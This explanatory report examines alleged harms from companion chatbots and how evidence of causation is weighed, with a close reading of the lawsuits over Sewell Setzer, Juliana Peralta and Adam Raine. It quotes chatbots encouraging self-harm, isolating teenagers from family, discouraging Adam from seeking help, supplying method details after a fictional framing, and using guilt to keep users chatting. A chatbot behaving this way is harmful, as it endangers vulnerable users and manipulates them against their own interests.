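# Harms from companion chatbot relationships: what transcripts, lawsuits and studies show

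## Companion chatbots, the harms alleged and what proving a cause requires

A companion chatbot is a program that people use for a continuing social, romantic or confiding relationship. Some companies build products for this purpose, but many people also form such relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI presents mainly as a tool for questions and tasks. Since 2024, families, state governments, journalists and researchers have presented evidence that these relationships harm some users. Wide attention began with the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. His mother later sued the company behind the app Character.AI. Most of the alleged harms involve emotional dependence, isolation or the mishandling of crises.

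### How the products work

Every current companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. On its own, the model has no fixed character and no memory of past conversations, so the company's software supplies both. Before each reply, the software sends the model a description of the character (name, temperament, history, way of talking), the recent conversation and often stored notes about the user. The model then writes a next message that fits.

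Character.AI users write these descriptions themselves and publish the characters for others to talk to. Many of the characters come from films, games and books. On Replika, which launched in 2017, each user names and designs a companion and chooses whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) lists voice calls and conversation memory among the features that promote intimacy on Replika. Memory lets a companion ask how last week's exam went, which makes it seem attentive.

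A companion chatbot is also available at any hour, and it rarely disagrees. Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter and validate the user. User feedback is one source of it. Character.AI users can rate a reply from one to four stars, and if a company adjusts its characters to such ratings, they will give more of the replies that please people, which are often the ones that agree with them.

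In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School tries to explain why people become attached to AI companions. He compares them with objects, celebrities, pets and other people on seven features, including responsiveness, apparent empathy and the appearance of needing care. Only AI companions have all seven. Friends and partners lack two of them, because they are not always available and sometimes judge. The comparison is conceptual and involves no measurement, but it explains why someone might become more attached to a companion than to a favourite singer or a diary.

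General assistants have most of these features too. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30, and found people confiding in ChatGPT and using Replika as a writing assistant. They cite earlier studies in which around a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion. Users' bonds with general assistants may usually be weaker than those with companion chatbots. In research that De Freitas describes, Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships.

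### How many people use them

User counts vary with the definition of a user. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026), who sued Character.AI in January, reported over 20 million monthly active users and over 180 million monthly visitors to its website. De Freitas gives 28 million active users. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the platform had more than 21 million US accounts in November, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The account total may include inactive users, and the count of minors would miss children who gave a false birth date.

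Manoli and colleagues report that Replika had over 30 million users by August 2024, while De Freitas gives 2.5 million. The larger figure probably includes everyone who ever signed up, but neither work defines what it counts as a user. De Freitas also gives 4 million users for Chai, an app with a feed of user-made characters, and over 660 million for the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce. ChatGPT passed 100 million users within two months of its release in 2022 and now has far more. If a modest share of its users confide in it, they could outnumber the users of most dedicated companion apps.

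De Freitas cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media use. Of the 1,060 American teenagers surveyed, 72% had tried an AI companion at least once and 13% used one daily.

Character.AI has changed a good deal since the events behind most of the lawsuits. In October 2025 it announced an end to open-ended chat for under-18s, as Nolan reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). A year later it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision, and in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It has since chosen a buyer that plans to keep the platform running. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists the court hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December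 2026, and states that users' chat histories will pass to the buyer but under-18 accounts will not. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes users who talk with characters for weeks or months while the company stores every exchange. A user's chat log, the full record of their conversations, is a much better guide to what happened than a selected excerpt.

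### What would count as observing each harm

Carla, a hypothetical user, is nineteen and had a spell of depression at sixteen. In September she moves to a new city for university, makes few friends and starts talking at night to a character on a companion app. By January she spends three hours a night there and has dropped the climbing club she joined in her first week. In February she tells the character that she does not want to go on living. It replies affectionately, in character, and does not suggest that she get help. Two weeks later she is in hospital after a suicide attempt.

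Emotional dependence means reliance on a chatbot for comfort that the user finds hard to stop and that causes distress or crowds out other parts of life. Using one for three hours a night does not by itself establish dependence. An observer would want to know whether Carla had tried to cut down and failed, whether she became distressed when the app was down, and whether her sleep or coursework had suffered, and would preferably check her account against usage records or a flatmate's account. Attachment does not establish dependence either. De Freitas looks for four signs of attachment: keeping the companion close, distress at separation, turning to it for comfort, and drawing confidence from it to do other things. Someone could show all four and be better off, and De Freitas argues that attachment to a companion can be beneficial.

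Isolation is a loss of contact with other people. To observe it, a researcher needs to compare, for example, how many people Carla saw in a week before she began using the chatbot and how many she saw later. Loneliness is a feeling and must be measured separately, because people can feel lonely in company or content by themselves. One route to isolation is displacement, in which time with the chatbot replaces time with people. The usual explanations are that the chatbot satisfies the desire for company or that people come to prefer its predictability. De Freitas adds another possibility, that users give a seemingly needy companion the care they would have given to friends, and offers it as a prediction for researchers to test.

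Crisis mishandling is a chatbot's failure to respond safely when a user discloses suicidal, self-harming or violent thoughts. Unlike dependence and isolation, it is visible in the transcript. At a minimum, a safe reply recognises the disclosure, gives no encouragement or practical help towards harm, and directs the person to human support. The reply Carla received did not direct her to human support, so it fails this standard whatever happened to her afterwards. Judging the chatbot's overall conduct requires reading more than that one message, since the same character might have urged her to call a helpline on five earlier nights.

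### Three claims that need separate proof

Public debate about a case like Carla's fails to separate three claims: that the chatbot said something harmful, that the user was harmed, and that the first caused the second. The log can prove what the chatbot wrote, and hospital records can prove the attempt. Together they make a persuasive story, but they don't show whether Carla would have made the attempt anyway.

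Even when a chatbot sends a harmful reply and the user comes to harm, the reply may not be the cause. Most people who receive a bad reply are presumably unharmed, and some people come to harm after months of blameless replies. The wording of allegations often hides the difference between sending harmful replies and causing harm. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Character.AI "encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation, and psychological manipulation". Read narrowly, this is a claim about what characters write to users, which logs could confirm or refute. Many readers will take it to mean that the app has caused users' deaths, which would require a different kind of evidence.

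### General and specific causation

Lawyers and epidemiologists distinguish between general and specific causation. General causation is whether the product can cause this kind of harm, or raises its rate, in a population. Specific causation is whether it caused harm to a particular person, such as Carla's attempt.

General causation can hold even when an individual claim fails, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 4 in every 1,000 students like Carla attempt suicide in a year without using a companion app. This is the base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs in a comparable population without the app. Suppose also that the rate among heavy users is 6 in 1,000, and that the app causes the difference. General causation then holds, but four of the six attempts would have been expected anyway, so the chance that the app caused any particular one is one in three. A civil court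 normally requires a claim to be more likely true than not, so Carla's would fail on these figures alone. Without other evidence, it would succeed only if the app more than doubled the rate. Facts about Carla could substantially raise or lower the probability that the app was the cause, such as what she wrote in the log that night or a relapse that had begun before she downloaded the app.

That calculation also assumes the app never prevents an attempt, but it may. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped keep them from suicide. If a product protects some people and endangers others, it could cause particular deaths without changing the overall rate.

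### Why heavy users may be worse off anyway

Carla's earlier depression is a possible confounder, something that leads both to heavier chatbot use and to worse outcomes. A confounder can produce a large difference between heavy and light users even if the chatbot has no effect. For example, suppose 400 of 1,000 heavy users have a history of depression, compared with 100 of 1,000 light users. If 20% of people with that history and 2% of everyone else reach a crisis within the year, regardless of chatbot use, the heavy users will have 92 crises and the light users 38. A survey without data on past depression would show more than twice the crisis rate among heavy users but could not show that depression explained the difference.

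Researchers can account for this by comparing people with similar histories, if they measured the right things. Carla's history also doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause. A person who has been depressed may be more easily hurt by a bad reply, and an event can have more than one cause.

Reverse causation is the possibility that the supposed effect came first. Carla was short of friends before she opened the app, so her loneliness may explain her three hours a night on it better than the reverse. There is good reason to expect this pattern. Manoli and colleagues note research in which people often turned to Replika when they were in psychological distress or had few chances of human company, and its popularity surged during the social distancing of the Covid-19 pandemic. A single survey that finds heavy users are lonelier therefore shows very little about which came first. Each can also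 contribute to the other, as when loneliness leads Carla to the app and her evenings there replace the climbing club.

Selection bias arises when the people studied were chosen, or came forward, for reasons linked to the harm. Carla's parents might sue, but the parents of a student who used the same app and had an uneventful year would have no reason to, so court files overrepresent the worst outcomes. Selection can also make harm look rarer than it is. Manoli and colleagues studied only people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and recruited some of them from social media groups for users of each chatbot. That sample suits a study of committed users' experiences, but people who quit in distress are less likely to be in such groups, and the sample can't be used to estimate how common harm is among users in general.

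### Which part of the product did it?

Even if Carla's family could show that she would have been safe had she never opened the app, it would still be unclear what about the app mattered. The answer depends on what the app is compared with.

The issue is the model's own words if the comparison is with the same app giving a better reply in February, and the product's design if the comparison is with a safer product giving the same reply. Design here means whether the company checks ages, alerts a person when someone discloses suicidal thoughts, limits long sessions, or sends notifications that draw users back. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned four companion services (Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI) about July to September 2025 and found that none had robust age checks, according to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. Character.AI has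 since made or announced several changes that do not require altering how its characters talk. It has brought in age checks in Australia and removed chat from its under-18 version there. It also announced measures in 2026 to direct users who express suicidal thoughts towards support and to monitor conversations more closely, according to Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

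Sometimes a chatbot's words are hard to separate from its design. De Freitas describes an audit in which five companion platforms responded to users' goodbyes with emotional appeals, such as guilt at leaving the companion alone, and the appeals kept people chatting longer. The appeal comes as a message from a character, but it also serves a business that earns money from engagement.

The remaining comparison is with some other absorbing pastime. If Carla had spent three hours a night on an online game, she might have lost the same sleep and left the same climbing club. To show that companion chatbots do more harm, researchers need a comparison group who spend their time on something else, and studies often lack one. De Freitas judges a four-week randomised trial and a twelve-month survey to be the two strongest studies of whether companions replace human company, but neither had a comparison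 group without AI.

### The kinds of evidence

The public evidence ranges roughly from single cases to experiments. A lawsuit begins with a complaint, whose allegations no court has yet tested. Stronger evidence may come out in discovery, when each side must hand over documents and give testimony.

| Evidence | What it is best at showing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Family lawsuits, against Character.AI and then OpenAI | What passed between one user and a chatbot before a harm | One side picks the excerpts, and many cases end before trial |
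| State lawsuits and regulators' inquiries | Which safeguards a company had, and what it knew | Allegations in the lawsuits; companies' own answers in the inquiries |
| Journalism and clinical case reports | That a harm occurred, and in what sequence | Reporters and doctors write up striking cases |
| Complete chat logs | What the chatbot wrote, and how often | Few people share their logs, and life outside the chat is missing |
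| User posts and interviews, including reactions when a companion changes | Attachment and distress as users describe them | People with strong feelings post most |
| Company usage figures | How many users show signs of crisis | Useless for causation without a base rate |
| Tests in which researchers pose as users | How a chatbot answers a disclosure | No real user, so no harm to observe |
| Surveys that follow users over time | Whether heavy use or loneliness came first | Unmeasured confounders |
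| Randomised trials | Whether use changes mood, loneliness or dependence on average | Too short and too small to detect rare events such as suicide |

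## Family lawsuits against Character.AI

Megan Garcia, a lawyer and the mother of Sewell Setzer III, sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not Julian De Freitas, the Harvard researcher), and Google, which had rehired both men that August in a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology. Families in Texas, Colorado, New York and elsewhere brought their own suits. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026, before any trial, so most of what the public knows about them comes from the families' side.

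### Ten months on the app

Setzer began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023. In an order of May 2025, Judge Anne Conway summarised what Garcia's complaint alleges happened next. Garcia included the order, with other court papers, in her testimony to a US Senate subcommittee (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*).

Setzer talked mostly with two characters from *Game of Thrones*, one of them Daenerys Targaryen, but also with many others, including one that claimed to be a licensed therapist. Garcia alleges that he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, left his school basketball team and did worse in his schoolwork. He also began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version, which replied faster. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media.

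On 23 February 2024, after he got into trouble at school, his parents took his phone away, intending to keep it until the end of the school year. Garcia alleges that he then tried to reach the app through her Kindle and her work computer. On 28 February he found the phone, exchanged a few messages with the Daenerys character and died by suicide.

Emotional dependence is the best supported of the three harms, partly because some of the evidence comes from outside the chat. In an undated journal entry, Setzer wrote that he could not go a single day without the character, and that when apart they both "get really depressed and go crazy". If Garcia's account of the entries and of Setzer's attempts to get back onto the app is accurate, he found the app hard to give up and was distressed without it. But he also listed "not being lonely" and his experiences with Daenerys among the things he was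 grateful for. He may have been dependent on the character and also found real comfort in it.

The evidence of isolation is less clear. He left a team and retreated to his bedroom, but anxiety can cause both, and the public record doesn't establish when his anxiety began. Garcia describes him as a sociable boy who did well at school until 2023, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. At a trial, each side could have checked that description against school and medical records.

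### The chat excerpts

Garcia's lawyers chose a few exchanges from months of conversation. In one, Setzer promised to "keep living and trying to get back to you", and the character asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women's romantic interest. That request, made to a 14-year-old, supports the allegation that the app drew him away from other people. However, his message opens with "I won't. Just for you", which reads like an answer to a plea not to hurt himself. The order does not reproduce the preceding message, but if it was such a plea, the same conversation also contains an attempt to discourage self-harm.

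In a second exchange, the character asked Setzer whether he had been considering suicide, and he mentioned a fear that was holding him back. In the original complaint, Garcia's lawyers wrote that the character told him this was no reason not to go ahead. The fuller reply in the screenshot, quoted by the ABA Journal, begins "Don't talk that way," so the reply may have been a muddled attempt to dissuade him. It was still unsafe, because its second half reads as encouragement and it did not direct him to human help. Garcia also alleges that the character kept returning to the subject of suicide. The full log would show how often it did so and what it wrote.

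In the last exchange, Setzer promised to come home to the character and asked, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" It answered, "please do my sweet king". Neither message mentions death. In the romance they had been acting out, coming home could simply mean a reunion, and the model was continuing the scene. A person who remembered his earlier disclosures might well have understood his words differently and called for help. Garcia told the senators that the platform had no way to alert an adult.

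At least one other message from those minutes exists. In a September 2025 court filing, Garcia's lawyers called it the most significant evidence so far and argued that it strongly supported a causal link. Its text is redacted in the public version of the filing. Garcia testified that she could not read her son's final words because the company had claimed them as confidential "trade secrets". If he stated plainly in the message what he was about to do, any affectionate reply to it would be far harder to defend. The message could also show how large a part the character played in his thinking that night, though it could not by itself show that he would have lived without the app.

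### Garcia's claims and the company's defence

Garcia brought claims for wrongful death, and for product liability and negligence over the app's design and lack of warnings. She also accused the defendants of deceptive trade practices, of profiting unfairly from her son's fees and data, and of intentionally inflicting emotional distress. Her lawyers presented the case as one about design. They argued in a March 2025 filing, quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, that the defendants had built a chatbot they knew, or should have known, would behave as it did.

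Character Technologies asked the court in January 2025 to dismiss the case. Its main argument was that the First Amendment protects people's right to receive speech as well as to speak. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes a later brief as saying that this right covers speech "regardless of its source". On this argument, holding the company liable for the characters' words would restrict what millions of other users could read. The company compared the case to one from the 1980s, in which parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide.

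The company also argued that Character.AI is a service, so the law on defective products does not apply. It said it had no legal duty to prevent a user's suicide because it had no special relationship with him, such as a hospital has with a patient in its care. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

These arguments left open whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death. At that stage, the defendants could not offer evidence of another cause.

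### The order of May 2025

When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour and decides whether there is a plausible legal claim on that basis. The judge does not weigh the other side's evidence about what happened. When Conway wrote that Setzer became addicted, she was repeating the complaint and had made no finding of her own.

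Conway first held that the company could base its free speech argument on its users' right to receive speech. She cited a case in which the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge a law that discriminated against some of the seller's customers.

Conway then asked whether the chatbot's output is speech at all. The company had compared its characters to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection. She found the comparison incomplete because the company had not explained how a chatbot resembles them. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through features like plot and dialogue. It is less clear that anyone is using a language model's words to communicate an idea.

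Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media moderation. Barrett reasoned that a company makes an expressive choice when it writes an algorithm to remove posts supporting a particular view. She doubted that the same is true of a company that leaves a language model to decide what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the second and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" its output to be speech at this stage. She did not rule that the output is unprotected, and the company could have raised the argument again after discovery.

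FIRE, a free speech group, urged an appeals court to review the ruling immediately. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, wrote that stringing words together is speech, and that the judge should have asked who was speaking. He partly blamed the defendants, because they had relied on the rights of listeners and avoided describing themselves as publishers. Goldman is probably right that a sentence is still speech even if its author is hard to identify. The company could still have lost on that view, since the law holds people liable for some kinds of speech, such as defamation.

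Conway looked for a middle position on product liability. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products, and they had refused to apply strict liability to the content of video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver.

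Conway therefore separated Garcia's complaints about content, which covered the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, from her complaints about design. The design complaints were that the app did not check users' ages, had no way for them to report problems or filter out indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product only so far as the claims arose from its design. She reasoned that conversations may have harmed Setzer, but that the alleged defects had made those conversations possible.

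This distinction would have mattered at trial because Garcia would have had to show that a design defect led to the death. An age check illustrates the difficulty. Until August 2024, the app stores rated Character.AI as suitable for ages 12 and up, so a check that only enforced the rating would have let a 14-year-old in. It could have protected him only if the company had also barred teenagers or given them a safer version.

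The characters' mannerisms are even harder to classify. They stammer and write "Uhm", which is both a design choice and part of what they say. Goldman argues that design cannot be separated from expression, because nobody can describe an app's defects without describing what it expresses. That seems too broad, since a missing reporting button has little to do with expression, but it is a serious objection to treating a character's manner of speech as a defect.

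The wrongful death claim went ahead along with most of the others:

| Claim | Result | Conway's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Allowed | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Failure to warn | Allowed | Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers |
| Breach of a Florida law against online sexual exploitation of children | Allowed | Neither side had properly argued whether the sexual chats met the law's definition |
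| Deceptive and unfair practices | Allowed | Characters insisted that they were real people, and Garcia alleged that her son believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Allowed | It was too early to decide whether Setzer got fair value for his fees and data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | There was no physical contact, the conduct was not aimed at Garcia, and she did not witness it |

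Conway also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as the maker of a component and for allegedly helping Character Technologies distribute a defective product. Garcia alleged that Google had provided the underlying model and essential computing power, and that Google staff had earlier warned that people would read too much into a chatbot's words. Google told the ABA Journal that it had never helped design or manage Character.AI's models. The judge postponed deciding whether a Florida court had authority over the two founders and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on that question.

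### The Texas and Colorado cases

In December 2024, the parents of two young people sued Character.AI in federal court in Texas. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit*, a republished NPR report, describes the messages they relied on. When a 17-year-old boy complained to a character about limits on his screen time, it replied that it was sometimes not surprised to read about children who kill their parents after years of abuse, and added, "I just have no hope for your parents". Another message described self-harm as feeling good. The parents allege that the boy harmed himself after such encouragement and that the chatbot convinced him his family did not love him.

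Their main allegations are therefore isolation from his family and crisis mishandling. They also argue that the company should have known the app could become addictive, which amounts to alleging dependence. The quoted messages do little to support that claim. The second child was nine when she first used the app. The complaint about her concerns sexual content and its effect on her behaviour, which is a different harm from these three.

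Character.AI let users rewrite a character's replies, so a screenshot could show words the model never produced. The app labelled edited replies, and the families' lawyers said that none of the chats in the suit had been edited. Their statement makes the excerpts more credible, although the defendants could have checked it against the company's records. It does not cover what came between the excerpts, or how the boy got on with his parents before he used the app. He was already angry about the screen-time limits when he mentioned them to the character, so the character cannot have started that argument, though it may have made it much worse.

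Character.AI would not discuss the suit with NPR, but said it had a separate model for teenagers that made sensitive content less likely. By then it had also added a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention hotline when self-harm came up. The earlier app could probably have had one too, but it is unknown whether Setzer would have acted on it.

The Colorado case, filed in September 2025, concerns Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide in November 2023 at age 13. The central allegation is that Juliana told a character called Hero she was suicidal, and that the app neither directed her to help nor alerted anyone who could have provided it. Her family also alleges that the app drew her away from family and friends. A chat log could establish what Hero replied. To show that a better reply would have saved Juliana, her family would need evidence about the rest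 of her life, including who else knew she was struggling and what help she was getting.

The Social Media Victims Law Center represented Garcia and the Texas families. Lawyers who specialise in such claims can find patterns that a single family would miss. They also have good reason to pick cases with alarming messages and severe harm, so the similarities between the complaints are weak evidence of what usually happens to teenagers on the app.

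### Settlement and bankruptcy

In court filings in January 2026, the parties announced a "settlement in principle", meaning that they had agreed to settle but still had to complete the formal agreements. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the settlement covered several suits, including those brought by families from Colorado, Texas and New York. The filings contained no admission of liability, and the companies did not disclose the terms, including how much the families will receive and which company will pay most of it.

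Settled lawsuits usually end in a dismissal with prejudice, which prevents the plaintiff from bringing the same claim again. Such a dismissal does not mean that a judge found the claim weak.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In a court application the next day, it attributed its lack of cash to high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had more than $50 million in debt. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character Technologies' intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

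The bankruptcy is poor evidence that the app caused deaths. Running large language models is expensive, and the company had stopped open-ended chat for minors a year earlier. Legal fees and investors' fear of a large verdict can also ruin a company that would have won its lawsuits.

The bankruptcy affects any family whose case is still open. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent, described a "wave of claims" about teenagers' mental health and suicides. A US bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits against the company, including any filed earlier in 2026. Families must usually submit a claim in the bankruptcy and compete with other creditors for limited money, while Kentucky pursues its own suit and other states contest the sale. The pause does not automatically protect Google or the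 founders, so a family that has not settled may find it more worthwhile to pursue them.

### What the settlements left untested

The Garcia case settled about four months before the discovery deadline of 4 May 2026. Shazeer had handed over about 430 documents by August 2025, and the September filing quotes sworn depositions by him and De Freitas. The families' lawyers had also filed spreadsheets of chats. The public version redacts Setzer's last message and much of the testimony about safety. The settlement removes the most likely occasion for making this material public.

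The next stage would probably have been summary judgment, when a judge reviews the evidence and decides whether any factual dispute needs a trial. Goldman identified several questions it could have answered. One was what Google and Character.AI had done about the early safety warnings, since later fixes might undermine the claim that Google knew the product was defective. Another was whether Garcia would have seen a warning on an app that her son used but she did not.

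Expert evidence would have mattered most for causation. Psychiatrists for each side could have reconstructed Setzer's last year from his medical records, his journal, his full chat log and interviews with people who knew him. Garcia's experts would have had to explain why they gave the app more weight than his anxiety, his trouble at school or the loss of his phone, and the company's experts to explain the journal entries. Each side could have cross-examined the other's experts, and the judge could have excluded any whose methods were unreliable. To establish general causation, Garcia would also have needed research showing that such an app can contribute to suicide.

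The 17-year-old in the Texas case survived, so unlike a user who had died, he could have testified about how he read the messages and whether he believed them. Doctors for both sides could also have examined him. His memory would have been imperfect, particularly after he had heard one explanation of what happened through the lawsuit, but lawyers could have compared it with the time-stamped log.

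The settlements are weak evidence of who would have won. Companies settle both strong and weak claims to avoid the cost, the publicity and the risk of a large award, and families have good reasons to accept, including money and an end to public argument about their child. In the cases that settled, no judge or jury heard both sides and decided whether the chatbot caused the harm. A jury would have had to answer that question, although its verdict would have covered only one person's case and might have been influenced by sympathy.

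The legal questions remain open too. The American Enterprise Institute commentary *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* predicted that the outcome of the Garcia case would influence how far the First Amendment protects AI-generated speech. The case produced a provisional ruling from one trial judge, which other courts may follow but do not have to.

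## Family lawsuits against OpenAI and the use of chat excerpts

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam, aged 16, had died by suicide that April after about seven months of regular ChatGPT use. Megan Garcia could not read her son's last messages, but the Raines found Adam's conversations on his devices, and their lawyers quote them at length. OpenAI later gave the court the full transcripts. *Raine v. OpenAI* is therefore the best public example of how both sides in a lawsuit use chat logs as evidence.

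### From homework to confiding

The family's fullest account is in the *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, filed in the autumn of 2025. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish, and to ask about universities and the driving test. Late that autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and anxious and had no happiness, and that his dog and grandmother had recently died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and invited him to say more. In December he told it that he sometimes found the thought of suicide calming. It replied that he was not alone, and that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch".

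According to the complaint, he used ChatGPT for under an hour a day in December and nearly four hours a day by March, often past 2 a.m. His lawyers allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed information about suicide methods and that he attempted suicide four times between 22 March and 4 April. He told ChatGPT that nobody else knew about the attempts. He had called it his "primary lifeline", according to the complaint.

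The hours and the secrecy support the allegation of emotional dependence, and he probably lost sleep because of the late nights. The quoted messages do not show him trying to cut down, so it is hard to tell whether he would have struggled to stop.

### Replies about his family

The isolation allegation rests on several of ChatGPT's replies. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". On 27 March, after he described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" to "avoid opening up to your mom about this kind of pain". Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually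 sees you."

That last exchange is the most damaging in the complaint, because Adam proposed a way of getting help and ChatGPT advised against it. The lawyers left out some words in the middle of the reply, but it is hard to imagine any that would make it safe. They also quote ChatGPT offering, in the same conversation, to help him work out who "might be safest" to talk to in real life.

These messages show ChatGPT discouraging contact with his family, but they don't show that he lost contact. Three days earlier, he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury and was upset when she said nothing, so he was evidently still looking to her for help. Relatives, friends and teachers could say whether he had spent less time with people since the previous September.

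### How the excerpts are cut

In one exchange about methods, the complaint replaces ChatGPT's reply with a bracketed note that it "initially resists, providing crisis resources". Adam then said he was asking on behalf of a fictional character, and ChatGPT answered. Readers can tell from the note that ChatGPT first gave a safer reply, but they cannot judge how firm it was.

The complaint quotes ChatGPT's final reply in three places and cuts it differently each time. The main account of that night ends the quotation after ChatGPT told Adam that his wish to die did not come from weakness. An earlier passage includes ChatGPT telling him the wish was "yours to own". Only the third version, fifteen pages after the main account, contains the words "before you lean into anything final" and a suggestion that they talk. The lawyers quote those words as an example of ChatGPT prolonging the conversation,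 but the words also read as an attempt to make him pause. None of the three versions includes a crisis line, so the full reply was probably unsafe too. Still, a juror who saw only the main account would think the reply was worse than it was.

### What the counts measure

According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, figures that Fortune (2025) and other outlets repeated. ChatGPT's total includes every mention, so a message giving the number of a suicide prevention line would add to it. ChatGPT also tends to write longer messages than a teenager does. Readers can't infer from the total that ChatGPT kept raising the subject, and they can learn little from it without knowing how many of the mentions were harmful.

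The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. But according to the complaint, his chats also rose from a few dozen a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. Both figures grew roughly tenfold, so the proportion of messages that were flagged may hardly have changed. The absolute number matters more for a safety team, because 20 such messages a week from a 16-year-old are a good reason for someone to review them.

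It is unclear whether OpenAI's systems raised these flags at the time. The complaint says they tracked Adam "in real-time". But Tech Policy Press shows that the same figures were in the original August complaint, which was filed before the family could obtain OpenAI's internal records through discovery. The lawyers may have run his messages through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to software developers. If so, the counts show what OpenAI's technology could detect but do not prove that it flagged the messages while Adam was alive. The tool gave his last photograph, which showed his preparations, a self-harm score of 0%, so an alarm based on that score alone would have missed his most urgent message.

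### The change in ChatGPT's rules

The amended complaint adds an allegation about ChatGPT's design, based on changes to OpenAI's rules on self-harm. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". In May 2024 OpenAI published a new rulebook, the Model Spec, under which ChatGPT was to let people in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". The family alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI took self-harm off the list of disallowed content and put it under a heading about taking extra care.

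The lawyers describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the sentence they quote is narrower. Someone who writes that they feel suicidal is not asking for content that promotes suicide, and a flat refusal could leave a frightened person with nobody to talk to. The 2024 instructions are reasonable as written. The stronger complaint is that ChatGPT followed the instruction to stay in the conversation but often neglected the one to get Adam help. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", and Adam's interactions were very long.

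The complaint also links the February revision to the rise in Adam's use. His use had been growing since the autumn, and one person's habits can change for many reasons. A sudden rise in use among teenagers generally at the time of the revision would be much better evidence, and OpenAI's records could show whether there was one.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its central claim, that a "full reading of his chat history" shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT".

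OpenAI points out that Adam told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The family's own complaint supports this, quoting him as writing, "I've been suicidal since I was like 11", in a passage the lawyers include because of ChatGPT's reply. This is a teenager's recollection, and medical records might contradict it. If it is true, it is more plausible that he would have died even if he had never used ChatGPT, though many people have such thoughts for years and survive. OpenAI also argues that he found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI service, and that he wrote of people close to him ignoring his cries for help.

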